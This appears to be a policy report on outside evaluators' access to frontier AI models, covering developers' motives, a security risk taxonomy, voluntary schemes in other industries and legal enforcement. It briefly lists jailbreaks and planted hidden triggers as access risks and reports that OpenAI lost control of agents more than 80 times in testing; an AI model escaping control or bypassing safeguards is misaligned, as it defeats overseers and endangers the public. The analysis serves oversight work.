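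## Why do developers limit access they have promised?

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised evaluators something like an employee's access, but two months later OpenAI signed much narrower agreements. Companies seldom explain such a gap fully, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from the limits themselves. They can do this to some extent because different worries should produce different limits. For example, a company that fears theft will guard its model's weights but has little reason to object to an unflattering paragraph in a report, which a company that fears embarrassment would strongly oppose.

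### Vague wording and control over who gets in

Developers can limit access more easily when their promises are vague. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what this means in practice. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, found a similar gap in OpenAI's own framework at the time, which mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for deciding whom to trust.

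Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because a test for bias and a test for biological knowledge need different kinds of access. But precise terms don't guarantee access. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. According to a disclosure reported by NPR, SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received four days. Vague wording lets a company give less access without openly breaking its word, but it doesn't explain why a company would want to.

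Developers also decide who gets access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish the power to decide what to test and how from control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by governments' AI institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control its resources had partial independence at most. That result follows partly from the paper's definitions, which count evaluators as independent only if they can continue without a supplier's approval. The distinction is still useful, because an evaluator can write every question in a test but depend on someone else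 for access to the model.

Researchers' access can be limited even when no company is in charge. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no published record of it running the models.

Control over who gets access has a legitimate use, since somebody has to keep criminals away from a model without safeguards. Like vague wording, it lets a company limit access but doesn't show why the company would do so.

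### Bad news, deadlines, secrets and staff

Developers may limit access because they fear unfavourable findings. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest inside companies, which judge whether their own models are safe while competing to release them. They mention pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. A company that pressures its own testers has even less reason to welcome outsiders it can't instruct. Charnock and colleagues say one risk of giving evaluators deeper access is damage to the company's reputation if worrying behaviour becomes public.

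The disputes over publication are further evidence that companies have a reason to avoid bad news. Anthropic can stop SecureBio from publishing a review, which goes well beyond removing trade secrets. But developers often cite outside findings about risks in the documents they publish with a new model, and OpenAI has agreed not to cut a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable. The evidence establishes that companies have this reason, but not that it decided any particular case.

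The evidence on release deadlines is more direct. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Longer tests may delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change so much over 20 business days that evaluators test a different version from the one released to the public. Evaluators could reduce this problem by repeating their most important tests on the final version, though this also takes time.

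Deadlines explain why tests before a launch are short, but not why a developer would suspend an academic's account months afterwards or withhold training data from an evaluator who has plenty of time. The developer also sets the launch date, so outsiders can often infer from a deadline how much the company values testing compared with an early release.

Trade secrets are a more specific worry. An evaluator who can see token probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's size and architecture, according to Charnock and colleagues. Someone who tests models for several developers could also accidentally pass know-how from one to another. This worry fits Anthropic's decision to withhold architectural details from METR. But companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers (people hired to break into their systems), as Brundage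 and colleagues note. Trade secrets are also a poor reason to stop an evaluator from reporting how a model behaves, unless the report would reveal how the company built the model.

Giving outsiders access also takes staff time. Employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and check what information leaves the company, and the few who know how to do this may be busy. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Limited staff time is a reasonable excuse for admitting two teams instead of ten, but a weak one for refusing things that take little effort, such as keeping an old version of a model available or telling rejected applicants why they failed.

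Evaluators are short of staff as well. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people to test frontier AI for safety. If every developer offered deep access tomorrow, there wouldn't be enough testers to use it. Some testing is therefore thin because there are too few evaluators, a shortage that more willing developers couldn't quickly fix.

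### What does a refusal cost?

A developer usually loses little by refusing access, so all these causes have more effect. A simple hypothetical example shows how competition can then lead two developers to withhold access even if both would be better off giving it.

Two developers each choose whether to give testers enough time before releasing a model. If both do, their models are safer, customers trust them more, and each developer earns 3. If neither does, each earns 2. If only one does, it launches late and earns 1, while its rival takes the customers and earns 4.

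| | B gives time | B withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives time** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A withholds it** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If developer A expects developer B to give testers time, A earns 3 by doing the same and 4 by withholding it. If A expects B to withhold time, A earns 1 by giving it and 2 by withholding it. A therefore withholds time in either case, and so does B, which faces the same payoffs. Each ends up with 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had given testers time.

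Withholding time is worth exactly 1 more to a developer whatever its rival does, so a penalty of more than 1 makes giving time the better choice. With a penalty of 1.5, for instance, a developer whose rival gives time earns 2.5 instead of 4 by withholding, compared with 3 by giving time. If the rival withholds, the developer earns 0.5 instead of 2 by withholding, compared with 1 by giving time.

This assumes that outsiders always detect withholding. The developer responds to the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If outsiders detect withholding only a quarter of the time, a penalty of 4 has an expected value of 1, which makes the developer indifferent between the two options. The penalty therefore has to exceed 4, which is more than the developer's payoff in any square of the table. If evaluators published the terms they received,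 as SecureBio did, and this raised the chance of detection to a half, a penalty of just over 2 would be enough.

Brundage and colleagues make the same argument without numbers. Testing always takes resources, so if only some companies take part, the responsible ones may be at a disadvantage. Neither their argument nor the invented example measures the size of this disadvantage.

The example also wrongly predicts that nobody will give access without a penalty, since OpenAI, Anthropic and others have given access for years. Altman's reply to Amodei, which matched a rival's offer on the day it appeared, fits the example fairly well, but Amodei's promise doesn't, because he said Anthropic would admit evaluators whatever its rivals did. Anthropic then gave METR broad access a month before OpenAI signed anything comparable.

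Part of the explanation may be that developers face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each of two developers gives testers time until the other withholds it, then never gives it again. A developer that withholds time earns 4 instead of 3 on that model but 2 instead of 3 on every later one, so it is worse off after two more launches. This only works if each company knows what the other has done, which confidential contracts make difficult.

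### What do developers gain from giving access?

Developers also benefit from access in ways the example leaves out. They gain expertise, some of it free, since METR doesn't charge for its risk assessments. Outsiders can question assumptions that a close-knit internal team no longer notices. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who see a company's internal results and methods may also find blind spots in its tests, or a danger threshold set in the wrong place.

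Testing can also help with sales and lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues argue that businesses and government agencies may prefer a developer whose safety claims outsiders have checked. Records of an independent assessment could help a company show a court that it took reasonable care. They could also help it buy insurance, because some insurers exclude harm caused by AI and would need better information about the risks to cover it. Most of this is a forecast about the market, written partly by people who want more auditing, so it's better evidence of what developers hope to gain than of what they have gained.

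Kembery and Reed argue that public commitments on access help governments judge how well companies regulate themselves. They also warn that badly designed policies could "diminish appetite for legislation" without making access decisions responsible. A company that prefers to avoid legislation can therefore benefit from a visible promise of access even if the access it provides is poor.

In the invented example, any private benefit worth more than 1 would make giving access the better choice even without a penalty. Such benefits can explain both why developers let evaluators in and why they do so for such a short time. Brundage and colleagues found that release documents sometimes leave evaluators unnamed and often omit their methods. A customer who reads only that outsiders tested a model can't tell whether they had four days or 20, so both earn the company about the same trust. The early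 days bring most of the reputational benefit, while the burden on the company keeps growing after that.

This explanation is an inference, but it fits the record better than the idea that developers simply oppose scrutiny. Publishing the length and scope of every test would help, because developers would then get more credit for allowing longer tests.

### How much does security justify?

Security is the best argument for limiting access, because nobody can recall a stolen model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the think tank RUSI, examines this argument in detail, drawing on three workshops and individual consultations that involved 39 experts in all. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers who test closed models, but not government testers. Google supported the project and developers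 took part in the workshops, which might have made the findings more cautious. Even so, the paper concludes that the risks don't call for a "blanket restriction".

It sorts the risks into seven categories:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy of the model.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the company trained the model to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.
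- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards, without changing it.
- Accidental exposure: a mistake reveals sensitive information.
- Credential compromise: an attacker gets hold of an evaluator's login details.
- Access persistence: an account stays open after the evaluation ends, and somebody uses it.

Any of these could lead to what the paper calls weaponisation, in which someone uses the model to cause real harm.

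Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They illustrate each category with real cases, but most of those did not involve evaluators. In the clearest exception, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This case is a strong reason not to send copies of a closed model's weights to outsiders, but a much weaker reason to refuse them experiments on the company's own servers.

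The paper then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. The ratings for the kinds researchers request most often are below.

| Kind of access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | Safety bypass | Theft, weaponisation, stolen credentials, persistence | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Reading its internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, weaponisation, stolen credentials | None |
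| Changing its internals | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, persistence | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, stolen credentials | Safety bypass |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, stolen credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |

A high rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access, not that an evaluator is likely to carry it out. The authors call their ratings "merely indicative". They consider changing a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, and prompting and test results the least risky.

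The ratings also don't measure how much risk a researcher adds to what the developer already accepts. Prompting gets a high rating for safety bypass, but a company that sells its model to the public has already let millions of people prompt it. Refusing credits to the university team with 5,000 pairs of job applications would remove almost none of that risk. Giving researchers a version without safeguards can add risk, because ordinary customers can't use that version.

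A similar distinction is needed for changes to a model's internals, which include fine-tuning, a service some developers have sold. The main risk of manipulation described in the paper is a lasting change that affects everyone who later uses the model. An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy can't cause that unless the company releases the copy. The copy could still be dangerous if it leaked, so it should stay on the developer's servers.

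#### The safeguards

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual protections. A developer could let evaluators study weights inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer system, but not export anything. It could also log their sessions, require hardware keys to sign in and set accounts to expire. Evaluators could undergo security checks, destroy data afterwards and agree to report any dangerous capability to the developer within a fixed number of hours. Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators receive safe-harbour terms for good-faith research in return.

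The developer is responsible for all the technical measures, and the two sides share most of the others. That division is sensible, but it lets a developer cite poor security as a reason to refuse access even when building the missing protection is its own job. The proposed list also lacks a separate entry for model manipulation, although sandboxed fine-tuning, listed under jailbreaks, would help. Charnock and colleagues caution that secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once, and that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently.

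Security justifies keeping weights on the developer's servers, vetting anyone who uses a model without safeguards, closing accounts on a fixed date, and leaving working attack instructions out of public reports. Limits on access to detailed internal test results are harder to judge, because the results can reveal both a model's weaknesses and a company's poor testing. A vetted evaluator could read them on site, while the public gets a summary.

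Security doesn't justify deleting an unflattering conclusion, concealing a redaction or admitting only friendly evaluators. It is also a weak reason to limit a test to four days. Longer access lets someone extract more information through repeated prompts, a risk the paper rates as medium, but session logs and an expiry date would reduce it. In its summary of the paper, RUSI recommends that security concerns not impede "safety-critical evaluation". A company that keeps evaluators out for fear of leaks may also fail to learn how attackers, who wouldn't ask for permission, could misuse its model.

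### Why might an evaluator soften its criticism?

A developer's power to limit access can affect a report even if the company never edits it. Brundage and colleagues explain that evaluators need good relations with developers to test future models, and may therefore avoid findings that could put their access at risk. METR acknowledged this incentive in a disclosure quoted by NPR, saying that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shared a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people working on the evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

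The pressure probably works through small choices, such as how to word a result. Suppose a model gives useful help with a dangerous task in three attempts out of ten. An evaluator could write that the model "provided useful help in several attempts" or that it "did not reliably provide useful help". Both are true, but the developer would much prefer the second. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model may choose the second without receiving a complaint or noticing why.

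Evaluators are also under pressure not to seem too friendly to developers, because they would lose the credibility that makes their work valuable. METR's disclosures are a sign that it takes this seriously. Nobody knows how often the wish for future access changes an evaluator's conclusions, and it would be difficult to find out because readers don't see what an evaluator decides to leave out.

Publication rights remove the developer's veto. An evaluator that can publish without permission, and say when it disagrees with a redaction, no longer has to choose between accepting the company's wording and publishing nothing. But the developer can still refuse it access for the next evaluation. Adan and colleagues therefore treat the freedom to judge and publish as only one condition of independence, along with the ability to run and repeat tests and to keep working over time.

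Outside funding is similarly limited because a charity's grant can replace a developer's fee but can't buy access to an unreleased model. An evaluator paid a fixed fee regardless of the results still hopes for more work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or a levy on the industry could pay for evaluations instead. Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. The paper doesn't recommend any one of these options because there is little evidence on how well they work.

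Who chooses the evaluator may matter more than who pays for the evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends requiring companies to fund evaluations without letting them select the evaluator. Developers then couldn't exclude a critic by declining to invite them. The paper also proposes letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. Under that rule, the evaluator with four days could report that it hadn't seen enough to judge, instead of offering a weak reassurance or making an accusation it couldn't support. The developer would then have to explain why the evaluator hadn't seen enough.

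## What do voluntary schemes in other industries show?

Only a few AI developers have promised outsiders access, and most of the promises are recent. Chemical companies and social media platforms have longer records. The American chemical industry has run a voluntary scheme since 1989, and because the law makes factories report their toxic emissions, economists can check whether members did better than non-members. Social media platforms gave researchers data voluntarily, later withdrew much of it, and now face a European law that requires access.

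### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of chemical companies, down from 30% a decade earlier. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and relations with local communities that every member had to adopt.

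According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. Members had to reduce waste continually, but a company could claim to have done so by using less paper in its offices. Members also graded their own progress. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association hadn't expelled anyone for falling short.

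King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, the US government's register of factories' toxic emissions, to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of phosgene (once a chemical weapon) counted for more than a pound of methanol. Then they estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and measured how far each facility was above or below that figure.

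Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly gap was about a ninth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much companies' results varied. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison had limited data, because it depended on companies that joined or left after 1990, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. The study is therefore good evidence that membership didn't bring a large benefit, but weak evidence that it did harm.

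The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, which the association could still have cited as a success. But after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have helped by drawing outside attention to companies that hadn't joined.

### Who chooses to join?

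Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because companies decide for themselves whether to join. Economists call this self-selection.

Suppose that ten factories each emit 100 tonnes of a chemical a year. Five have already ordered equipment that will cut this to 60 tonnes, and the other five's emissions will fall to 95. The government then launches a free scheme that awards certificates to members, and the five with new equipment sign up. The scheme has no effect on emissions, because every factory does what it had already planned to do. But a year later, members have cut their emissions by 40% and non-members by 5%, and the difference of 35 percentage points could be mistaken for the scheme's effect.

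A useful scheme can also look useless if the factories with the worst problems join to get help or to deflect criticism. This might have happened in King and Lenox's study.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for self-selection in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, partly by looking for reasons to join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with the plant they were examining. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they use Dow Chemical as an example. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the scheme without directly changing how much that plant pollutes. A change in Louisiana would then be more likely to come from the scheme. The reasoning fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and copies it in Louisiana, so they ran statistical checks on the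 assumption that pressure over one plant doesn't directly affect pollution at another.

A published study of one voluntary scheme covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to between three and four years of that decline.

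The exact figure deserves some caution because the size of the harm evidently depends on the data and the method. The draft used a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to a plant's number of employees. It found no reduction on average, and an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the final paper found that the scheme made the average member cleaner.

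Responsible Care did better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a much smaller fall of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

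Companies may have taken accidents more seriously than routine emissions because an explosion destroys their own property and makes the news, while emissions mostly harm other people. If so, a voluntary scheme works best where members would benefit from following its rules anyway, as AI developers benefit when a tester finds a security flaw without publicizing it.

### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to help cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. About 1,300 companies agreed. The agency gave them publicity and certificates, but set no individual targets and no penalty for dropping out.

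By the EPA's count, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But the baseline was set three years before the programme began, so companies could count cuts they had already made. Laws and an international treaty also restricted some of the chemicals.

In *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) corrected for self-selection and found that chemical companies' participation led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. Participation also reduced companies' current return on investment but improved investors' long-run expectations. The lower short-term return is some evidence that participants did real work.

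Later researchers disagreed. *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) examined companies in 19 industry groups and attributed the fall to a trend independent of the programme. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) studied 197 companies that had all joined. A company could join without every factory making its own commitment, so the study compared the factories that had committed with those that hadn't. Among 2,034 factories, it found that commitment made no difference to emissions.

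That result is limited, because a comparison among a company's factories could miss the benefit if the programme had led the company to clean up all of them. In *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) used factory-level records and found that participants did cut releases faster than non-participants. The effect looked weaker when they used records of which companies, rather than which factories, had joined.

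The programme may have helped some participants, but the 50% fall doesn't measure how much. It is similarly unclear how much effect the White House commitments had, since OpenAI had used outside testers before it signed them.

### What happened to researchers' access to social media?

Social media is a closer comparison for AI in one respect, because researchers there also want to examine systems that a company controls.

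Twitter was for years one of the easiest platforms to study. From 2021 it gave approved academics free use of an API that covered its whole archive of public posts, and each could collect up to 10 million posts a month. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and in February 2023 it announced the end of free access. Many university projects couldn't afford the prices it introduced that year, which were $100 a month for 10,000 posts and $5,000 a month for 1 million, a tenth of what an academic had previously received for free.

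Meta owned CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists and researchers used it to track false stories, sometimes to Meta's embarrassment. The company closed it on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election, although researchers had asked it to wait. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some information that CrowdTangle lacked. But users had to apply for access, and commercial news organisations, which had relied on CrowdTangle, were generally ineligible.

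A company can also keep providing access but supply poor data. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a data set it had given to academics left out about half of its American users. The academics hadn't been able to detect the omission themselves, and some had to reconsider work they had already done.

#### A right to ask

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers research into "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health.

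Qualifying researchers can apply directly to the platform for data that is already public. For internal data, they apply to the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, which is often Ireland. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The regulator, not the platform, decides whether they qualify. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and it must then suggest an alternative. A company that breaks the act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

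The act entered into force in November 2022, but researchers couldn't use the right to internal data until the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Before then they could use only the provision on public data, and platforms disputed its scope. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X, formerly Twitter, to give the campaign group Democracy Reporting International data about Germany's election. X challenged the order, and the election took place before the dispute was resolved.

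The European Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. By then, the provision on internal data had been available to researchers for only a few weeks, so the early record offers little evidence of how well it works.

There were some smaller gains. TikTok opened its research API to European academics in 2023, as the act's duties approached. In April 2024 the Commission began an investigation of Meta that covered its plan to close CrowdTangle. Under the threat of a penalty, Meta added live public dashboards the next month for the European Parliament elections, one for each member state, but it shut them down along with CrowdTangle in August.

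Platforms are still reluctant to share data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, but a rejected researcher can now complain to someone other than the company, and the platform can be fined for refusing. Neither was possible when Twitter withdrew its free API.

### What did the better schemes have in common?

A believable threat of regulation comes up repeatedly in the evidence on effective voluntary schemes. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, the management scholar Andrew King says that effective programmes rely on that threat, or on pressure from campaign groups, to discipline their members. He says they also have clear, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for changing the rules.

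In 2007 Ohio asked 100 of its biggest polluters to join a voluntary scheme called Tox-Minus. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, found that the invitation itself led to a significant fall in air emissions, whether or not a factory joined. Factories may have taken a letter from the environmental regulator as a sign that it was watching them. Griffiths and colleagues also review research on the EPA's 33/50 scheme and report that companies with earlier government inspections were more likely both to join and to reduce their emissions. According to Innes and Sam (2008), the EPA had called participation "enforcement neutral", meaning that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement, but companies may have hoped that it would.

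Sanctions matter too, and somebody outside the industry may have to impose them. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body that the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessments to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Power companies also competed less than chemical companies did, so sanctions may explain only part of the institute's success.

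Denmark offered energy-intensive companies a rebate on green taxes if they agreed to improve their efficiency. Those that broke the agreement had to repay the full rebate. Estimates of the energy or emissions saved ranged from 2% to 8%, according to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, a review of schemes in the United States, Europe and Japan. German industry began a climate programme with neither incentives nor threats, and its cement makers improved their fuel efficiency no faster than they had over the previous two decades.

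The review found that stronger incentives only slightly increased what each participant achieved, but greatly increased how many companies took part. Across the energy programmes, the effect was never more than 10% and usually nearer 5%. An effect that size can be worthwhile, but the reviewers found it hard to recommend voluntary programmes to a government that wanted major changes in behaviour.

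Weak goals are another common fault. EPOnline's *Study* (2008) describes how Darnall and Sides combined nine earlier studies and linked disappointing results to undemanding targets. Some companies outside the schemes may have set themselves harder targets.

Evidence is mixed on whether outside monitoring makes voluntary schemes more effective. Responsible Care required third-party certification from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant average effect on accidents.

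One possible reason is that the original codes prescribed management practices but set no limits on emissions, so a certifier could confirm that a company had followed them all while its pollution stayed the same. The White House Accord's audits of companies' controls could have the same problem.

### Why is access to AI harder to measure?

Economists could test Responsible Care because members and non-members had to report the same chemicals to the same federal register. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many other industries. AI developers have no comparable register of the access they give.

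Access also has no obvious unit. Suppose one developer gives evaluators 20 days with its public chatbot, and another gives them five days with training records and a version of the model without safeguards. Anyone studying deception would choose the second, even though it is shorter. If a government rewarded companies for the number of days, companies would have a reason to offer long but shallow access.

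Measuring pollution takes judgement too. King and Lenox had to decide how much worse one chemical was than another, and their weights matched an alternative set from the EPA only moderately well. But they could repeat their analysis with different weights because the underlying figures existed. For most AI evaluations, nobody outside the companies has the underlying figures.

There are also too few developers for this kind of statistical comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join a scheme at about the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. Sixteen companies, including most of the leading developers, made the White House commitments, which left no large group of similar companies to compare them with.

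A voluntary register would help, but companies that join it might not perform better than those that don't. Griffiths and colleagues describe a study of a voluntary register where American companies could report cuts in greenhouse gases to the Department of Energy. Participants' emissions rose, while non-participants' emissions fell.

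## Can a voluntary promise be enforced, and what do binding rules add?

A promise of access can become legally enforceable if a developer signs a contract, sells to a government that insists on access, or misleads customers about what it does. An academic who is refused access by a developer can use almost none of these routes. Binding rules in American states and the EU go further, but they mostly help auditors and regulators.

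### Contracts and government purchases

American and English courts normally enforce a promise only if it is part of an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something. If METR promises confidentiality, Anthropic promises access in return, and both intend the agreement to bind them, METR could sue over a breach. The public gives nothing in return for a promise that a company makes in a press release or on its website, so it normally can't sue if the company breaks that promise.

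Even an evaluator with a contract would gain little from suing. Courts usually award money to cover a loss, and an evaluator that got four days of testing instead of 20 may not have lost any money. Suing could also jeopardize its chance to test the company's next model. A more useful contract would specify the consequence of a breach, for example that a developer must disclose in its launch documents that it cut the test short.

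English law also lets two parties give outsiders the right to enforce a term of their contract. A contract between UK AISI and a developer could therefore let approved universities study a model and enforce that right themselves, but only if the developer agreed to include the term.

A government buyer has more bargaining power because the developer wants the sale. An agency could demand a version of the model to test without safeguards, and refuse to pay until the developer provided it. In the US, a supplier that lies about its compliance to get paid can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. But these terms affect only companies that want the contract, and an agency would probably seek access for its own testers before seeking it for academics.

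### When is a broken promise deceptive?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, a company's statement, omission or action is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's decisions about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

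The FTC would have a strong case if a developer told business customers that independent experts test every major model for at least 20 working days before release, but gave its only evaluator four days with a model before releasing it. The claim would be specific and false, and a reasonable customer would take it literally. An employer choosing a model to sort job applications might well rely on it, and the FTC generally presumes that express claims are material.

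If the developer had written that it "works with outside experts as appropriate", the FTC would have very little basis for a deception claim. The Seoul commitments are vague in the same way. Deception law gives companies a reason to word their promises vaguely, because it works best when a promise is precise.

Sam Altman's September promise of employee-like access falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI later signed much narrower agreements, but the phrase has no settled meaning, and a company that changes its plans hasn't necessarily lied about them. The FTC would also have to show that evaluators' access matters to customers, which is plausible for a bank buying a model but much less so for someone using ChatGPT to plan a holiday. OpenAI published many of the narrower terms in November, so it is harder to argue that customers were misled after that.

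The FTC's privacy cases show how it can enforce a company's promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises, and the company accepted an order that required regular outside assessments. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated that order. The penalty depended on the earlier order, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under Section 5. A similar order against an AI developer could legally require it to admit an outside assessor. But the order would be of little use to an academic who was refused access, because private individuals can't sue under Section 5.

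#### The inquiry and the California lawsuit

The FTC opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told ABC News that the inquiry concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

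In October the agency sent subpoenas to both companies. The subpoenas covered security incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials, according to an Axios source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing materials are the most relevant here, because a deception case starts with what a company told its customers. But these accounts don't mention promises of access, and Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that at the start of October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

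California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out two claims. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and includes an allegation that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The other is that unsafe testing created a public nuisance. (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) runs the two together.)

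The first claim more directly tests whether voluntary promises can have legal consequences. If California wins, other states could try the same argument against a developer that misdescribes its outside testing. But this case is about safety in general, and a court could find OpenAI's statements misleading without considering what evaluators received.

The lawsuit could also reveal more than an evaluation would. Attorney General Rob Bonta complains that the extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the case goes ahead, the state can demand documents and question staff under oath. OpenAI's spokesperson cited the independent reports the company had published as evidence of its openness. Developers can evidently use outside scrutiny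 in their defence, even when they had some control over what the public read.

California wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. OpenAI reportedly told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The penalty per defendant would be $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents once each, which is trivial for OpenAI, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

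The allegations remain unproven, and no court had ruled on either claim as of IBTimes UK's report. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified.

### What do the state laws require?

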